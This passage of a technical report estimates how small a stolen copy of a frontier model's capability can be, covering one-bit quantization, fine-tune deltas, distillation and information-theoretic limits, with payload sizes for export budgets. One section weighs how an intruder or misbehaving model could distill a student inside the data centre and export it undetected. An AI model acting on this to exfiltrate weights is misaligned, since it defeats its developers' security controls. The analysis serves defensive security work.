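The process used 128 text samples, about 260,000 tokens, and took under two hours on one processor for a 7-billion-parameter model. Using eight times as much text lowered that model's perplexity from 10.34 to 8.85, so the one-bit format can probably achieve better results than those published.

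*ShamAN-Q* (Mei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps NanoQuant's format and improves the search. NanoQuant weights each row and column of the error separately. ShamAN-Q also accounts for which inputs and which outputs vary together, and remeasures this as compression changes the model. It also moves rank between layers while keeping the total size constant. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for the Qwen3 base models.

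| Version | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 12.66 | 9.39 | 7.89 | 7.00 | 6.37 |
| NanoQuant, 1 bit | 27.56 | 19.21 | 14.29 | 12.47 | 10.92 |
| ShamAN-Q, 1 bit | 22.96 | 16.72 | 13.80 | 11.82 | 10.91 |
| ShamAN-Q, 0.8 bits | 27.51 | 18.84 | 17.27 | 14.77 | not reported |
| ShamAN-Q, 0.55 bits | 38.80 | 25.63 | 24.24 | 18.21 | not reported |

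ShamAN-Q clearly improves on low-rank compression with 16-bit factors. The best ordinary low-rank copy of the 8-billion-parameter model in Shao and colleagues' tests has a perplexity of 10.34 at 12.8 bits per weight and 18.40 at 9.6 bits, while ShamAN-Q reaches 11.82 at one bit.

Compressing a larger model to one bit is no better here than simply using a smaller model. The 4-billion-parameter model at one bit has a higher perplexity than the uncompressed 0.6-billion-parameter model, and both files are about 1.2 GB if the compressed model's embedding matrix stays at 16 bits. Rounding that matrix to two bits, as ThinkBit does, would shrink the larger model's file to about 0.55 GB, but the smaller model also fits in 0.40 GB at four bits.

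The most striking size in the NanoQuant paper has the same weakness. Chong and colleagues compress Llama-2-70B from 138 GB to 5.35 GB, which matches their 0.55-bit setting, where its perplexity is 9.82. Llama-2-13B compressed to one bit is smaller, at about 2.2 GB, and has a lower perplexity of 8.71. *LittleBit* (Lee, Kim and colleagues) uses longer training to reach 0.1 bits per weight and fits Llama-2-13B into less than 0.9 GB. At that size, the embedding matrix and output head would make up most of the file if they stay at 16 bits.

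NanoQuant and ShamAN-Q report perplexity and scores on short multiple-choice questions, but neither tests long reasoning, code or agent tasks. The ShamAN-Q figures come from single runs. NanoQuant's one-bit copy of the 8-billion-parameter model averages 48.9 on six multiple-choice tests, compared with 71.2 for the original and roughly 37 for guessing, so it keeps only about a third of the original's lead over guessing. Copies with much milder damage fail at competition mathematics, so these copies would very likely fail too without a lot more training. PrismML's one-bit models show that such training can help, but they use a different format.

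### Models fine-tuned from a public base

The position changes if the protected model started as a public one. Many developers take an open-weight model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. Someone who wants the result can download the base model and needs only the difference:

$$\Delta = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, keeps the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base model small by design. The developer freezes the base model and, for each weight matrix W, trains two thin matrices A and B, together called an adapter, so that the fine-tuned matrix is W + AB. Because the adapter is low-rank from the start, keeping it small doesn't discard anything the model already uses, as truncating W would.

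A rank-r adapter for an m × n matrix contains r(m + n) numbers. In the 8-billion-parameter example model, each layer has three feed-forward matrices of 4,096 × 14,336. If each layer also has two attention matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 and two of 4,096 × 1,024, the sum of m + n over the seven matrices is 81,920. Over 32 layers, an adapter for all these matrices therefore contains 2.6 million numbers per unit of rank.

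| Rank | Numbers in the adapter | Size in bf16 | Share of the 16 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 million | 5 MB | 0.03% |
| 16 | 42 million | 84 MB | 0.5% |
| 64 | 168 million | 336 MB | 2.1% |

If the developer fine-tuned all the weights instead, nothing forces the difference to have low rank, and truncating it may fail as it does for whole models. Rounding it works better. *BitDelta* (2024) keeps only the sign of each change and one scale α per matrix:

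$$W_{\text{fine-tuned}} \approx W_{\text{base}} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\Delta)$$

A short round of training then adjusts the scales so that the model's outputs match those of the original fine-tuned model. The paper reports minimal loss of performance. The signs take 1 GB for the example model.

A one-bit copy of the whole model is as large as a one-bit copy of the changes but much less accurate, because rounding error scales with the size of the numbers being rounded. Rounding normally distributed numbers to one bit leaves an error of about 36 percent of their squared size. If the changes are typically 2 percent as large as the weights, rounding them to one bit leaves an error of 36 percent of 0.0004, or about 0.00014 of the squared size of the weights. Rounding the weights themselves to two bits leaves an error of 0.146, about a thousand times more.

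Exporting only the difference between two models reduces how much data has to leave the protected environment. *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper* (2024), which builds on BitDelta, points out that this doesn't reduce the memory needed to deploy a single model, because the recipient still has to load the full base model and add the difference. In the example, the recipient holds 17 GB, 16 GB of which was a free download.

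An exact copy of the difference can also be small. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found reinforcement learning makes small and relatively sparse changes to a model. If training altered one weight in ten, a map of the altered weights and their new 16-bit values would take about 2.1 bits per weight in the model.

### How few numbers can carry a gain in reasoning

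Adapters can teach reasoning, not only style or facts. *Tina* (2025) describes a family of models made from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with LoRA and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training favors the attempts that earn a reward. Morris and colleagues asked how far such an adapter can shrink. Even at rank 1, LoRA needs millions of numbers for a model of this class, so they designed a smaller kind of update, TinyLoRA:

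$$W' = W + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top$$

U, Σ and V hold the largest terms of the singular value decomposition of W, which anyone with the base model can compute. The P's are fixed random matrices, which anyone can regenerate from the same seed. Only the v's are trained, and many matrices can share them, so the whole update can be a handful of numbers.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The average covers six mathematics tests.

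| Trained numbers | Size in bf16 | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 26 bytes | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 392 bytes | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 201 kB | 92.8 | 78.0 | 16.7 | 54.6 |
| All 7.6 billion | 15.2 GB | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Thirteen numbers bring two thirds of the improvement that full training brings, and 196 bring 87 percent.

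A method for solving mathematics problems cannot fit in 26 bytes. Morris and colleagues suggest that the base model already contained the knowledge and needed only a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. The Qwen models' original training data may also have included similar problems. Llama models responded less than Qwen models, hardly improving on GSM8K with fewer than five trained numbers and needing about 500 to reach 85 percent.

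How small an update can be depends heavily on the kind of training. In a separate experiment on GSM8K, where the model scored 76 percent before this training, reinforcement learning reached 91 percent with 13 trainable parameters and 95 percent with 120. Training on worked solutions reached only 83 and 84 percent with the same parameter counts, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to catch up. Morris and colleagues explain that a reward for a right or wrong answer provides at most one bit of information per attempt, whereas a model that imitates a written solution has to absorb all its details, relevant or not.

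These results cover only mathematics, and the updates were tiny from the start. Morris and colleagues do not offer a way to shrink a finished fine-tune to 13 numbers. An outsider with the public base model and a set of problems with known answers could run the same training and would have no need to steal the result. A difference is more worth stealing if it contains knowledge that is not public, which probably takes more space. In these experiments, imitation training worked best with at least a million trained numbers, or 2 MB, which is still a tiny fraction of the model.

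Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to come within 5 percent of the result of full training. Morris and colleagues expect that a handful might be enough to adapt a trillion-parameter model to many tasks.

### When the base model is private

All these savings depend on the recipient already having the base model, because an adapter or a set of signs is useless without the weights it modifies. They therefore apply to a protected model that someone fine-tuned from public weights, but not to one that a developer trained from scratch and never released.

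Another public model of the same size cannot replace the missing base, because separate training runs produce unrelated weights even if the models behave alike. If the two sets of weights have about the same magnitude, their difference is about 1.4 times as large as either one, so it is harder to compress than the private model itself. Rounding and pruning therefore determine how small a copy of a privately trained model's weights can be, unless its base has already leaked. If it has, every later fine-tune of that base can be stored as a small difference from it.

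## Training a smaller student model

Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate the protected model, the teacher, whereas rounding, pruning and factorization start from the protected model's own weights. Only the student counts toward the payload. A student with 30 billion parameters takes 15 GB at 4 bits per parameter, while a trillion-parameter teacher would take 125 GB even at one bit. Published students nearly match their teachers on standard mathematics tests but do worse on harder problems and factual recall.

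### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

In ordinary training, a model reads a text, and each step raises the probability of the token that actually came next. In distillation, the target is the teacher's whole list of probabilities for the next token. The usual measure of the student's error, which *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a standard choice, is the KL divergence

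$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p_v \ln\frac{p_v}{q_v}$$

where p is the teacher's probability for token v and q is the student's. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and the vocabulary has only three tokens.

| Next token | Teacher, p | Student, q | p ln(p/q) | Push from distillation | Push from a text that continues with "mat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.236 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
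| sofa | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.2 |
| moon | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.110 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

The divergence is 0.126, and it would be zero if the two lists were the same. The last two columns show how strongly one training step pushes the student's score for each token up or down. Distillation pushes in proportion to p − q, so it does not push "sofa" in either direction. Ordinary training pushes "sofa" down because this text happened to continue with "mat". The student then needs many more texts to learn that cats also sit on sofas.

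Some versions of distillation first divide all the scores by a number called the temperature. A temperature above 1 flattens the probabilities and gives unlikely tokens more influence. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) got the best students at a temperature of 1, which leaves the scores unchanged.

The student can also learn from the teacher's text alone. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* points out that training the student in the ordinary way on many of the teacher's answers tends toward the same goal. Someone who can only read a model's answers can therefore still distill it.

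### Fixed text and the student's own text

Training on text the teacher generated gives the student no practice recovering from its own mistakes. Thinking Machines, an AI company, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely contain the positions a beginner gets into.

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text, which the teacher corrects token by token, as in OnQ. In Thinking Machines' version, each token gets a penalty of ln q − ln p, where q is the student's probability for that token and p is the teacher's. Training makes tokens with high penalties less likely.

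In the example, the penalty is 1.10 when the student writes "moon" and −0.34, a small bonus, when it writes "mat". The average penalty, weighted by the student's own probabilities, is 0.161. This average is the reverse KL divergence, the same formula with p and q exchanged.

The gain in efficiency is large, because the teacher comments on every token, while reinforcement learning gives one grade for the whole answer. Thinking Machines quotes results for Qwen3-8B from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025):

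| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed teacher text | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines repeated the experiment in its own setup. Training on 400,000 fixed prompts with written solutions brought the student's score on AIME 2024 to 60 percent. On-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts then raised the score to 70 percent. Extrapolation suggests that reaching 70 percent with fixed solutions alone would have taken about 2 million prompts.

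On-policy distillation needs constant access to the teacher's probabilities. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) notes that only someone with the teacher's weights has this access, so the method is mainly open to people working where the teacher runs. Developers there use it routinely, for large models as well as small ones. For example, NVIDIA trained its flagship Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialized teachers, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026).

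### Student size, teacher quality and training data

Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss, which is the logarithm of its perplexity, and found that the student's loss follows

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

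Here L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's parameter count, and D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on. L̃_S is the loss the student would reach with ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The remaining letters are fitted constants. The last bracket shrinks as the student and its training data grow. The factor before it grows when the teacher is much better than the student. The formula predicts losses to within about 1 percent.

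The teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss. A better teacher helps up to a point, after which the student gets worse because the teacher's predictions become too hard for it to imitate. Researchers call this the capacity gap. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the best choice of teacher also depends on how long the student trains.

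The most useful finding for an export limit is that ordinary training, given enough data, always matches distillation. A teacher makes it easier to train a good model of a given size, but the best possible student with 30 billion parameters is no better than the best possible model of that size trained without a teacher. These experiments measured loss on English web text, so they don't show how well a student reasons.

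Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, did a similar study for mathematics, with 25 combinations of Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They first trained the teachers with reinforcement learning and then had every student learn from every teacher. If G is the share of test problems the student gets right at its best, and G_T the teacher's share, their fit is

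$$1 - G = 0.97\; N_S^{-0.30}\; N_T^{\,0.27}\; (1-G_T)^{0.95}$$

with both sizes in billions of parameters. For teachers larger than the student, the formula uses the size and score of a teacher as large as the student. Doubling the student's size while keeping the same smaller teacher removes 19 percent of its errors. The 7-billion-parameter student rose from 72.7 percent with the smallest teacher to 81.9 with the largest. The 0.5-billion-parameter student did best with the 3-billion-parameter teacher, at 40.8 percent, and fell to 37.7 with the largest.

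A bigger teacher brought little benefit in two other experiments. In *ScaleDiff* (2025), students that learned from difficult problems solved by the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 did only slightly better than students of Qwen3-8B. In *KDFP* (2026), replacing a 2.8-billion-parameter teacher with one of 6.9 billion lowered the best average score by 1.3 percent, and using five times as much training data did not improve it either. Even the larger dataset had only 500 million tokens, so *KDFP* is weak evidence about large training runs.

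A thief gains little by distilling a secret model for mathematics if a public model is nearly as good a teacher. This does not apply to skills that no public model has.

### What students keep and what they lose

The Qwen3 report gives scores for two teachers and several of their students. Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-14B were distilled from Qwen3-235B and the smaller Qwen3-32B. The other two students, one based on a Llama model and the other on a Qwen model, were trained on answers generated by DeepSeek-R1.

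| Test | Qwen3-235B (teacher) | 30B student | 14B student | DeepSeek-R1, 671B (teacher) | 70B Llama student | 32B Qwen student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 96.8 | 97.3 | 94.5 | 94.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 85.7 | 80.4 | 79.3 | 79.8 | 70.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 81.5 | 70.9 | 70.4 | 70.0 | 56.3 | 49.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 70.7 | 62.6 | 63.5 | 64.3 | 54.5 | 54.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 71.1 | 65.8 | 64.0 | 71.5 | 65.2 | 62.1 |
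| Tool calls (BFCL) | 70.8 | 69.1 | 70.4 | 56.9 | 49.3 | 53.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 92.7 | 89.5 | 88.6 | 92.9 | 89.3 | 88.2 |
| Chinese exams (C-Eval) | 89.6 | 86.6 | 86.2 | 91.8 | 71.8 | 82.2 |
| Regional knowledge, 44 languages | 78.7 | 71.9 | 71.7 | 82.7 | 62.1 | 68.0 |

The 14-billion-parameter student has 6 percent as many parameters as its larger teacher and keeps 99 percent of that teacher's score on MATH-500, 90 percent on LiveCodeBench and 86 percent on AIME 2025. DeepSeek's students lose more, and the 32-billion-parameter one keeps only 71 percent of its teacher's score on AIME 2025. As with rounding, most of the loss doesn't show up on the easy tests. None of these tests includes software tasks with a hundred or more steps, where the rounded copies in earlier sections did worst.

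Results also depend on the model the student starts from. Thinking Machines reports that, after training on 800,000 prompts with DeepSeek-R1's answers, an older Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters reached 55.5 percent on AIME 2024, and one with 14 billion reached 69.7 percent. A newer Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, which learned from a later version of R1, reached 86 percent. At 4 bits per parameter, the Qwen3 model would take about 4 GB.

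The Chinese exam scores suggest that students gain little factual knowledge from a teacher's answers. The Llama student is more than twice as large as the Qwen student and had the same teacher, yet it scores ten points lower. It most likely started with less knowledge of China, and training on R1's reasoning did not fill the gap. Thinking Machines cites earlier research in which students trained on fixed answers copied a teacher's style and confidence but not its accuracy.

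Longer training on more varied text would help, but a small model can store fewer facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open models of known size on up to 1,400 questions about obscure facts. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in total parameters. On that trend, a 30-billion-parameter student would score about 24 points below a trillion-parameter teacher. A search engine can supply missing facts if they are public.

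### How small the student's payload is

| Copy | Size |
|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter teacher, 4 bits | 500 GB |
| Kimi-K2.5 with 2-bit experts | 294 GB |
| Trillion-parameter teacher, 1 bit | 125 GB |
| 30-billion-parameter student, 4 bits | 15 GB |
| 30-billion-parameter student, 2 bits | 7.5 GB |

The 15 GB student's size equals 0.12 bits per parameter of the teacher. No published method compresses a large model's own weights nearly that far while preserving its reasoning.

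Rounding and distillation also combine well. Qwen3-14B is a distilled student, and ThinkBit's two-bit copy of it takes 3.74 GB. The 235-billion-parameter teacher takes 470 GB in bf16, about 126 times as much. On MATH-500, the two-bit copy scores 94.8 and the teacher 98.0. On the two AIME competitions, the copy scores 57.7 and the teacher averages 83.6. Different groups ran the tests, so the comparison is approximate.

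Distillation accounts for only part of Qwen3-14B's ability. Much of it comes from the huge amount of ordinary text that Alibaba trained the model on before any teacher was involved. A fair way to measure what the teacher adds is to compare the student with a model of the same size trained without one. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, on-policy distillation beat reinforcement learning by 7 points, although both versions had already trained on teacher text.

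### Students trained inside the protected environment

An intruder or misbehaving model that trains the student on the servers holding the teacher can use the teacher's full probabilities for on-policy distillation, and has to export only the finished student.

If the student started from a public model, only its difference from that model has to be exported. A one-bit version of the changes to a 30-billion-parameter student takes about 3.8 GB. A rank-32 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter example model takes 168 MB. In mathematics experiments by Thinking Machines, rank-32 adapters did 13 percent worse than full fine-tuning after training on fixed text, and 6 percent worse after on-policy distillation.

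The cost depends on the starting point. Training costs about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A new 30-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter needs

$$6 \times (3\times10^{10}) \times (6\times10^{11}) \approx 1.1\times10^{23}$$

operations, before counting the teacher's work. On a processor that manages 400 trillion useful operations per second, this is about 75,000 GPU hours, or three days on a thousand GPUs, and the best small models train for far longer. The on-policy run by Thinking Machines, which started from an 8-billion-parameter model that already reasoned well, took about 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations, including the teacher's. That is some 650 times less.

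Greenblatt judged that it would be very hard to train an imitation in the data center without detection. He is more likely to be right about a student trained from scratch than about one that starts from a public model. Alibaba reports 1,800 GPU hours for Qwen3-8B, which is about nine days on one server with eight GPUs.

An attacker who steals a small specialist student could also use it to improve a larger public model. In every case where Bao and colleagues had a small teacher train a larger student, the student outperformed its teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a method that compares a small model before and after reinforcement learning and transfers the change to a larger one. Training the small model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, took about 160 hours on 32 GPUs, while transferring the gain to a 7-billion-parameter model took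 about 4 hours on 8. A similar transfer from a 1.7-billion-parameter model brought Qwen3-4B to 63.5 percent on AIME 2025, the same score as reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B itself. These results cover only mathematics with checkable answers, and the larger models could have learned the same skills without the small ones.

### Outputs used to train a student elsewhere

In the other case, customers, or people posing as customers, collect the teacher's answers and train a student on their own computers, so no weights leave. The table assumes 4 bytes per token for plain text and one to two bits after lossless compression.

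| Teacher output | Plain text | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion tokens | 4 GB | 0.13–0.25 GB |
| 4 billion tokens (400,000 solutions of 10,000 tokens) | 16 GB | 0.5–1 GB |
| 100 billion tokens | 400 GB | 13–25 GB |
| 600 billion tokens (20 per parameter for a 30-billion-parameter student) | 2,400 GB | 75–150 GB |

Text that teaches a public model to reason can take up less space than the finished student. If the teacher had to generate all the training text for a new student, that text would take up more space than the student, but this is unnecessary because ordinary text is freely available.

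The teacher's probabilities take up far more space than its text. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the probabilities for a billion tokens take up 256,000 GB. Engineers can store probabilities for only the most likely tokens, and Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B models 40x faster with TRL* describes a version that compares just one token at each position. Plain text still takes up the least space per token.

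AI companies say others are already distilling their models this way on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). According to VentureBeat, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these and concentrated on coding and tool use. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting nearly 29 million exchanges in about two months (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026). By September, it had accused seven Chinese laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's summary of a news report (*Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

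Nobody has published the average length of these exchanges. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes billions of tokens over millions of exchanges, which fits an average of very roughly 1,000 tokens per exchange. The table uses that figure.

| Accusation | Exchanges | Plain text | Compressed |
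|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories, February 2026 | 16 million | 64 GB | 2–4 GB |
| Alibaba, June 2026 | 29 million | 116 GB | 4–7 GB |
| Alibaba, September 2026 (may include the June figure) | 151 million | 604 GB | 19–38 GB |

Even the largest of these collections is smaller than Rinberg's estimate of OpenAI's daily output. An export budget can't stop this kind of copying without also cutting off customers, because the text leaves as ordinary answers. The three US agencies therefore recommend other measures, such as spotting suspicious accounts and subtly altering the answers those accounts receive.

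China's commerce ministry said the American accusations have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both came out later in 2025. Even if all the counts are right, they measure only how much text was collected, and nobody has measured how much that text improved the student models.

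### The falling size of a fixed capability

Since the best student is no better than the best model of its size, the smallest useful student shrinks whenever developers learn to train better small models. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) tracks this with capability density, the number of parameters a reference model would need for the same score divided by the model's actual number. Li gives the law's doubling time as about 3.5 months. The size needed for a fixed capability would then fall as

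$$N(t) = N_0 \times 2^{-t/3.5}$$

with t in months. That is nearly elevenfold per year, so a 15 GB student would have a 1.4 GB equivalent twelve months later.

The real rate is probably slower. Li illustrates the law with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter one from 2023 on general tests. That tenfold reduction in size over three years means capability per parameter doubled about every 11 months. *Densing Law of LLMs* also acknowledges that nobody can yet measure a model's absolute level of capability, and it relies on widely used benchmarks, whose scores can rise because developers train for them.

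Still, small models have improved at reasoning. Among 30 open models Li compared, scores on GPQA-Diamond rose by about 2 points per month at a fixed size. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and would take 671 GB at 8 bits, scored 70.0 on the 2025 AIME. PrismML's 27-billion-parameter ternary model from July 2026, which fits in 5.9 GB, scored 87.5 on the 2026 AIME. The problems change each year, but not by enough to explain why a file about a hundredth of the size scored higher.

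Factual recall has not shown the same improvement. Li examined 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that, at a fixed size, accuracy on obscure facts rose by 0.13 points per month, which is indistinguishable from zero. The densing law predicts a rise of 1.29 points per month. A student that has to know as many obscure facts as a 30-billion-parameter model from 2023 therefore still needs about 30 billion parameters.

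## Theoretical limits on how few bits can hold a model

Information theory sets a minimum error for storing random weights in a given number of bits, and the best codes at two bits per weight already come close to it. Counting arguments also limit how many facts a file can hold. Neither result gives a minimum size for a useful copy, because it does not have to reproduce the original's weights and may need only a small part of its knowledge.

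### The rate-distortion bound

Rate-distortion theory, which goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon, describes the trade-off between the number of bits per value (the rate R) and the error that remains (the distortion D). For independent values from a bell curve with variance 1, no method can bring the mean squared error below

$$D \ge 2^{-2R}$$

At zero bits per value, the best guess for every value is zero and the error is 1. Each additional bit per value divides the smallest possible error by four.

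The bound follows from counting. A long list of n such values is a point in n-dimensional space, at a distance of about √n from the origin. A file of nR bits can take 2ⁿᴿ different forms, so it can point to at most that many reconstructions. To keep the mean squared error at D, balls of radius √(nD) around the reconstructions have to cover nearly all the places where the list could be. A ball of radius √n has (1/√D)ⁿ times the volume of one of the small balls, so the file needs at least

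$$2^{nR} \ge \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\right)^{n}$$

forms, which rearranges to the bound above.

### Measured rounding error

Sukthanker and Cameron measured the error of ThinkBit's rounding on random numbers from this bell curve. The table compares their results with the smallest possible errors. It also gives −½ log₂ D, the number of bits that a perfect code would need for the same error D.

| Code | Bits per weight, without scale | Measured error | Smallest possible error | Bits a perfect code would need | Possible saving |
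|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ternary | 1.58 | 0.190 | 0.111 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| 2-bit | 2 | 0.150 | 0.0625 | 1.37 | 0.63 |
| 3-bit | 3 | 0.041 | 0.0156 | 2.30 | 0.70 |

Perfect coding would therefore save roughly 0.4 to 0.7 bits per weight without increasing the error. A file of a trillion two-bit weights would shrink from 250 GB to 171 GB.

ThinkBit wastes these bits because it rounds each weight separately, and most of the waste would remain whatever values it rounded to. *Computed Permutation Trellis Coding* (Balın, 2026) measures a code in effective bits, the number of bits a perfect code would need for the same error. The best possible code that treats each value separately has 1.54 effective bits when it uses two bits per value, 2.43 when it uses three and 3.36 when it uses four.

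### Codes that nearly reach the bound

Coding many weights together recovers most of the loss. In Balın's trellis code, the decoder reads the file as one stream. At two bits per weight, it moves forward two bits for each weight but uses the last 16 bits to compute its value, so every stored bit helps determine eight weights. The encoder searches for the stream whose decoded values are closest to the real weights. The code achieves 1.95 effective bits when it stores two bits per weight, 2.94 at three and 3.93 at four.

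van der Ouderaa, van Baalen and colleagues (2026), in *Leech Lattice Vector Quantization for Efficient LLM Compression*, round 24 weights at a time to a point of the Leech lattice, the densest way to pack equal spheres in 24 dimensions. At two bits per weight, their error is 0.078, about half of ThinkBit's and a quarter above the minimum.

These gains carry over to language models. Balın compressed two Llama 3.1 models with three different codes, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. At every size, the code with more effective bits kept the model's predictions closer to the original's. In the 70-billion-parameter model, each additional effective bit cut the divergence to about a quarter. Van der Ouderaa and colleagues compressed Qwen3-8B to two bits without any retraining. With GPTQ and rotated weights, the model scored 29.9 on MMLU, barely above guessing. With the lattice code it scored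 69.3, compared with 74.9 for the original.

At two bits per weight, a perfect code would use only 0.05 fewer bits per weight than Balın's, saving about 6 GB for a trillion weights. Making files much smaller therefore requires accepting more error or exploiting something that the bell-curve model leaves out.

### Where the assumptions fail

Real weights are close to independent draws from a bell curve, but not exactly that. Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2026) note in *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II* that weights start training as such draws and that their statistics remain largely similar afterwards. The exceptions, mostly in older models, include outliers and matrices of reduced rank.

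For a given variance, the bell curve is the hardest distribution to compress, so the bound for real weights is lower. The distribution's shape alone makes little difference, since the bound would fall by only 0.1 bits if the weights followed a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails. Patterns across many weights could lower the bound further, but low-rank factorization works poorly, which suggests that the simplest such patterns are weak.

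A larger correction comes from the fact that some errors matter more than others. Suppose half the weights in a layer multiply inputs that are four times as large as the rest, so that their squared errors count 16 times as much. With perfect coding at two bits each, every weight has an error of 1/16, and the average weighted error is 8.5/16, or 0.53. If the important weights get three bits and the others one, their errors are 1/64 and 1/4. Both groups then contribute a weighted error of 0.25, so the total has halved with no increase in size. In general, the best division of bits saves

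$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the importances}}{\text{geometric mean of the importances}}$$

bits per weight compared with an equal division, which is 0.54 bits in this example. The formula holds as long as every weight gets some bits. With a tighter budget, the least important weights get none.

Lifar, Savkin and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a practical method called WaterSIC. It rounds weights in finer steps when their input is hard to predict from the other inputs, then compresses the rounded numbers losslessly. They prove that, for bell-curve weights and small errors, WaterSIC comes within 0.255 bits per weight of the limit, while GPTQ can be arbitrarily far from it. However, Ordentlich and Polyanskiy calculate that on the actual inputs to Llama-3-8B's layers, GPTQ with randomly rotated weights is only about 0.1 bits worse than WaterSIC.

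That calculation assumes small errors, and the differences at two bits are larger. The next table gives Lifar and colleagues' perplexities for Qwen3-8B at 2.125 bits per weight.

| Method | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 9.73 |
| GPTQ | 57.51 |
| GPTQ with lossless coding | 13.97 |
| WaterSIC | 11.37 |
| WaterSIC with retrained scales | 10.18 |

At one bit, even WaterSIC with retrained scales leaves the small Llama-3.2-1B with a perplexity of 30.5, compared with 9.8 for the original.

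These bounds also concern the error in each layer's output, not in the model's answers. Errors in different layers can partly cancel out, as they did when ThinkBit retrained its scales. *Rate Distortion For Model Compression* (2018) measures the error in the whole model's output, which is closer to what a user cares about. But it treats the model as one of infinitely many draws from a distribution, so it gives an average number of bits, not the minimum for a particular model.

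No version of the theory predicts how much error in the weights would make a model lose a capability. At half a bit per weight, the smallest possible error for normally distributed weights is 50 percent of their variance. Only an experiment can show whether a model with that much error can still do anything useful.

### How many facts a parameter can hold

Another way to look for a minimum size is to measure how much information a model has stored. A file of S bits can take only 2ˢ forms, so it cannot hold more than S bits of unrelated facts.

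In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun. These attributes have about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so each person's facts amount to 47.6 bits, plus a few more for the name. They used the probabilities that a model gave to the correct facts to calculate how many bits it must have stored, ignoring the wording of the sentences.

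When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored at most 2.0 to 2.3 bits per parameter, regardless of depth or width. When each fact appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Mixing seven parts useless text with one part biographical text cut storage at 100 appearances by another factor of 20, but putting a special marker before the biographical text reduced that loss to a factor of 2. Models trained on ordinary web text, where many facts are rare, may therefore store far less than 2 bits per parameter.

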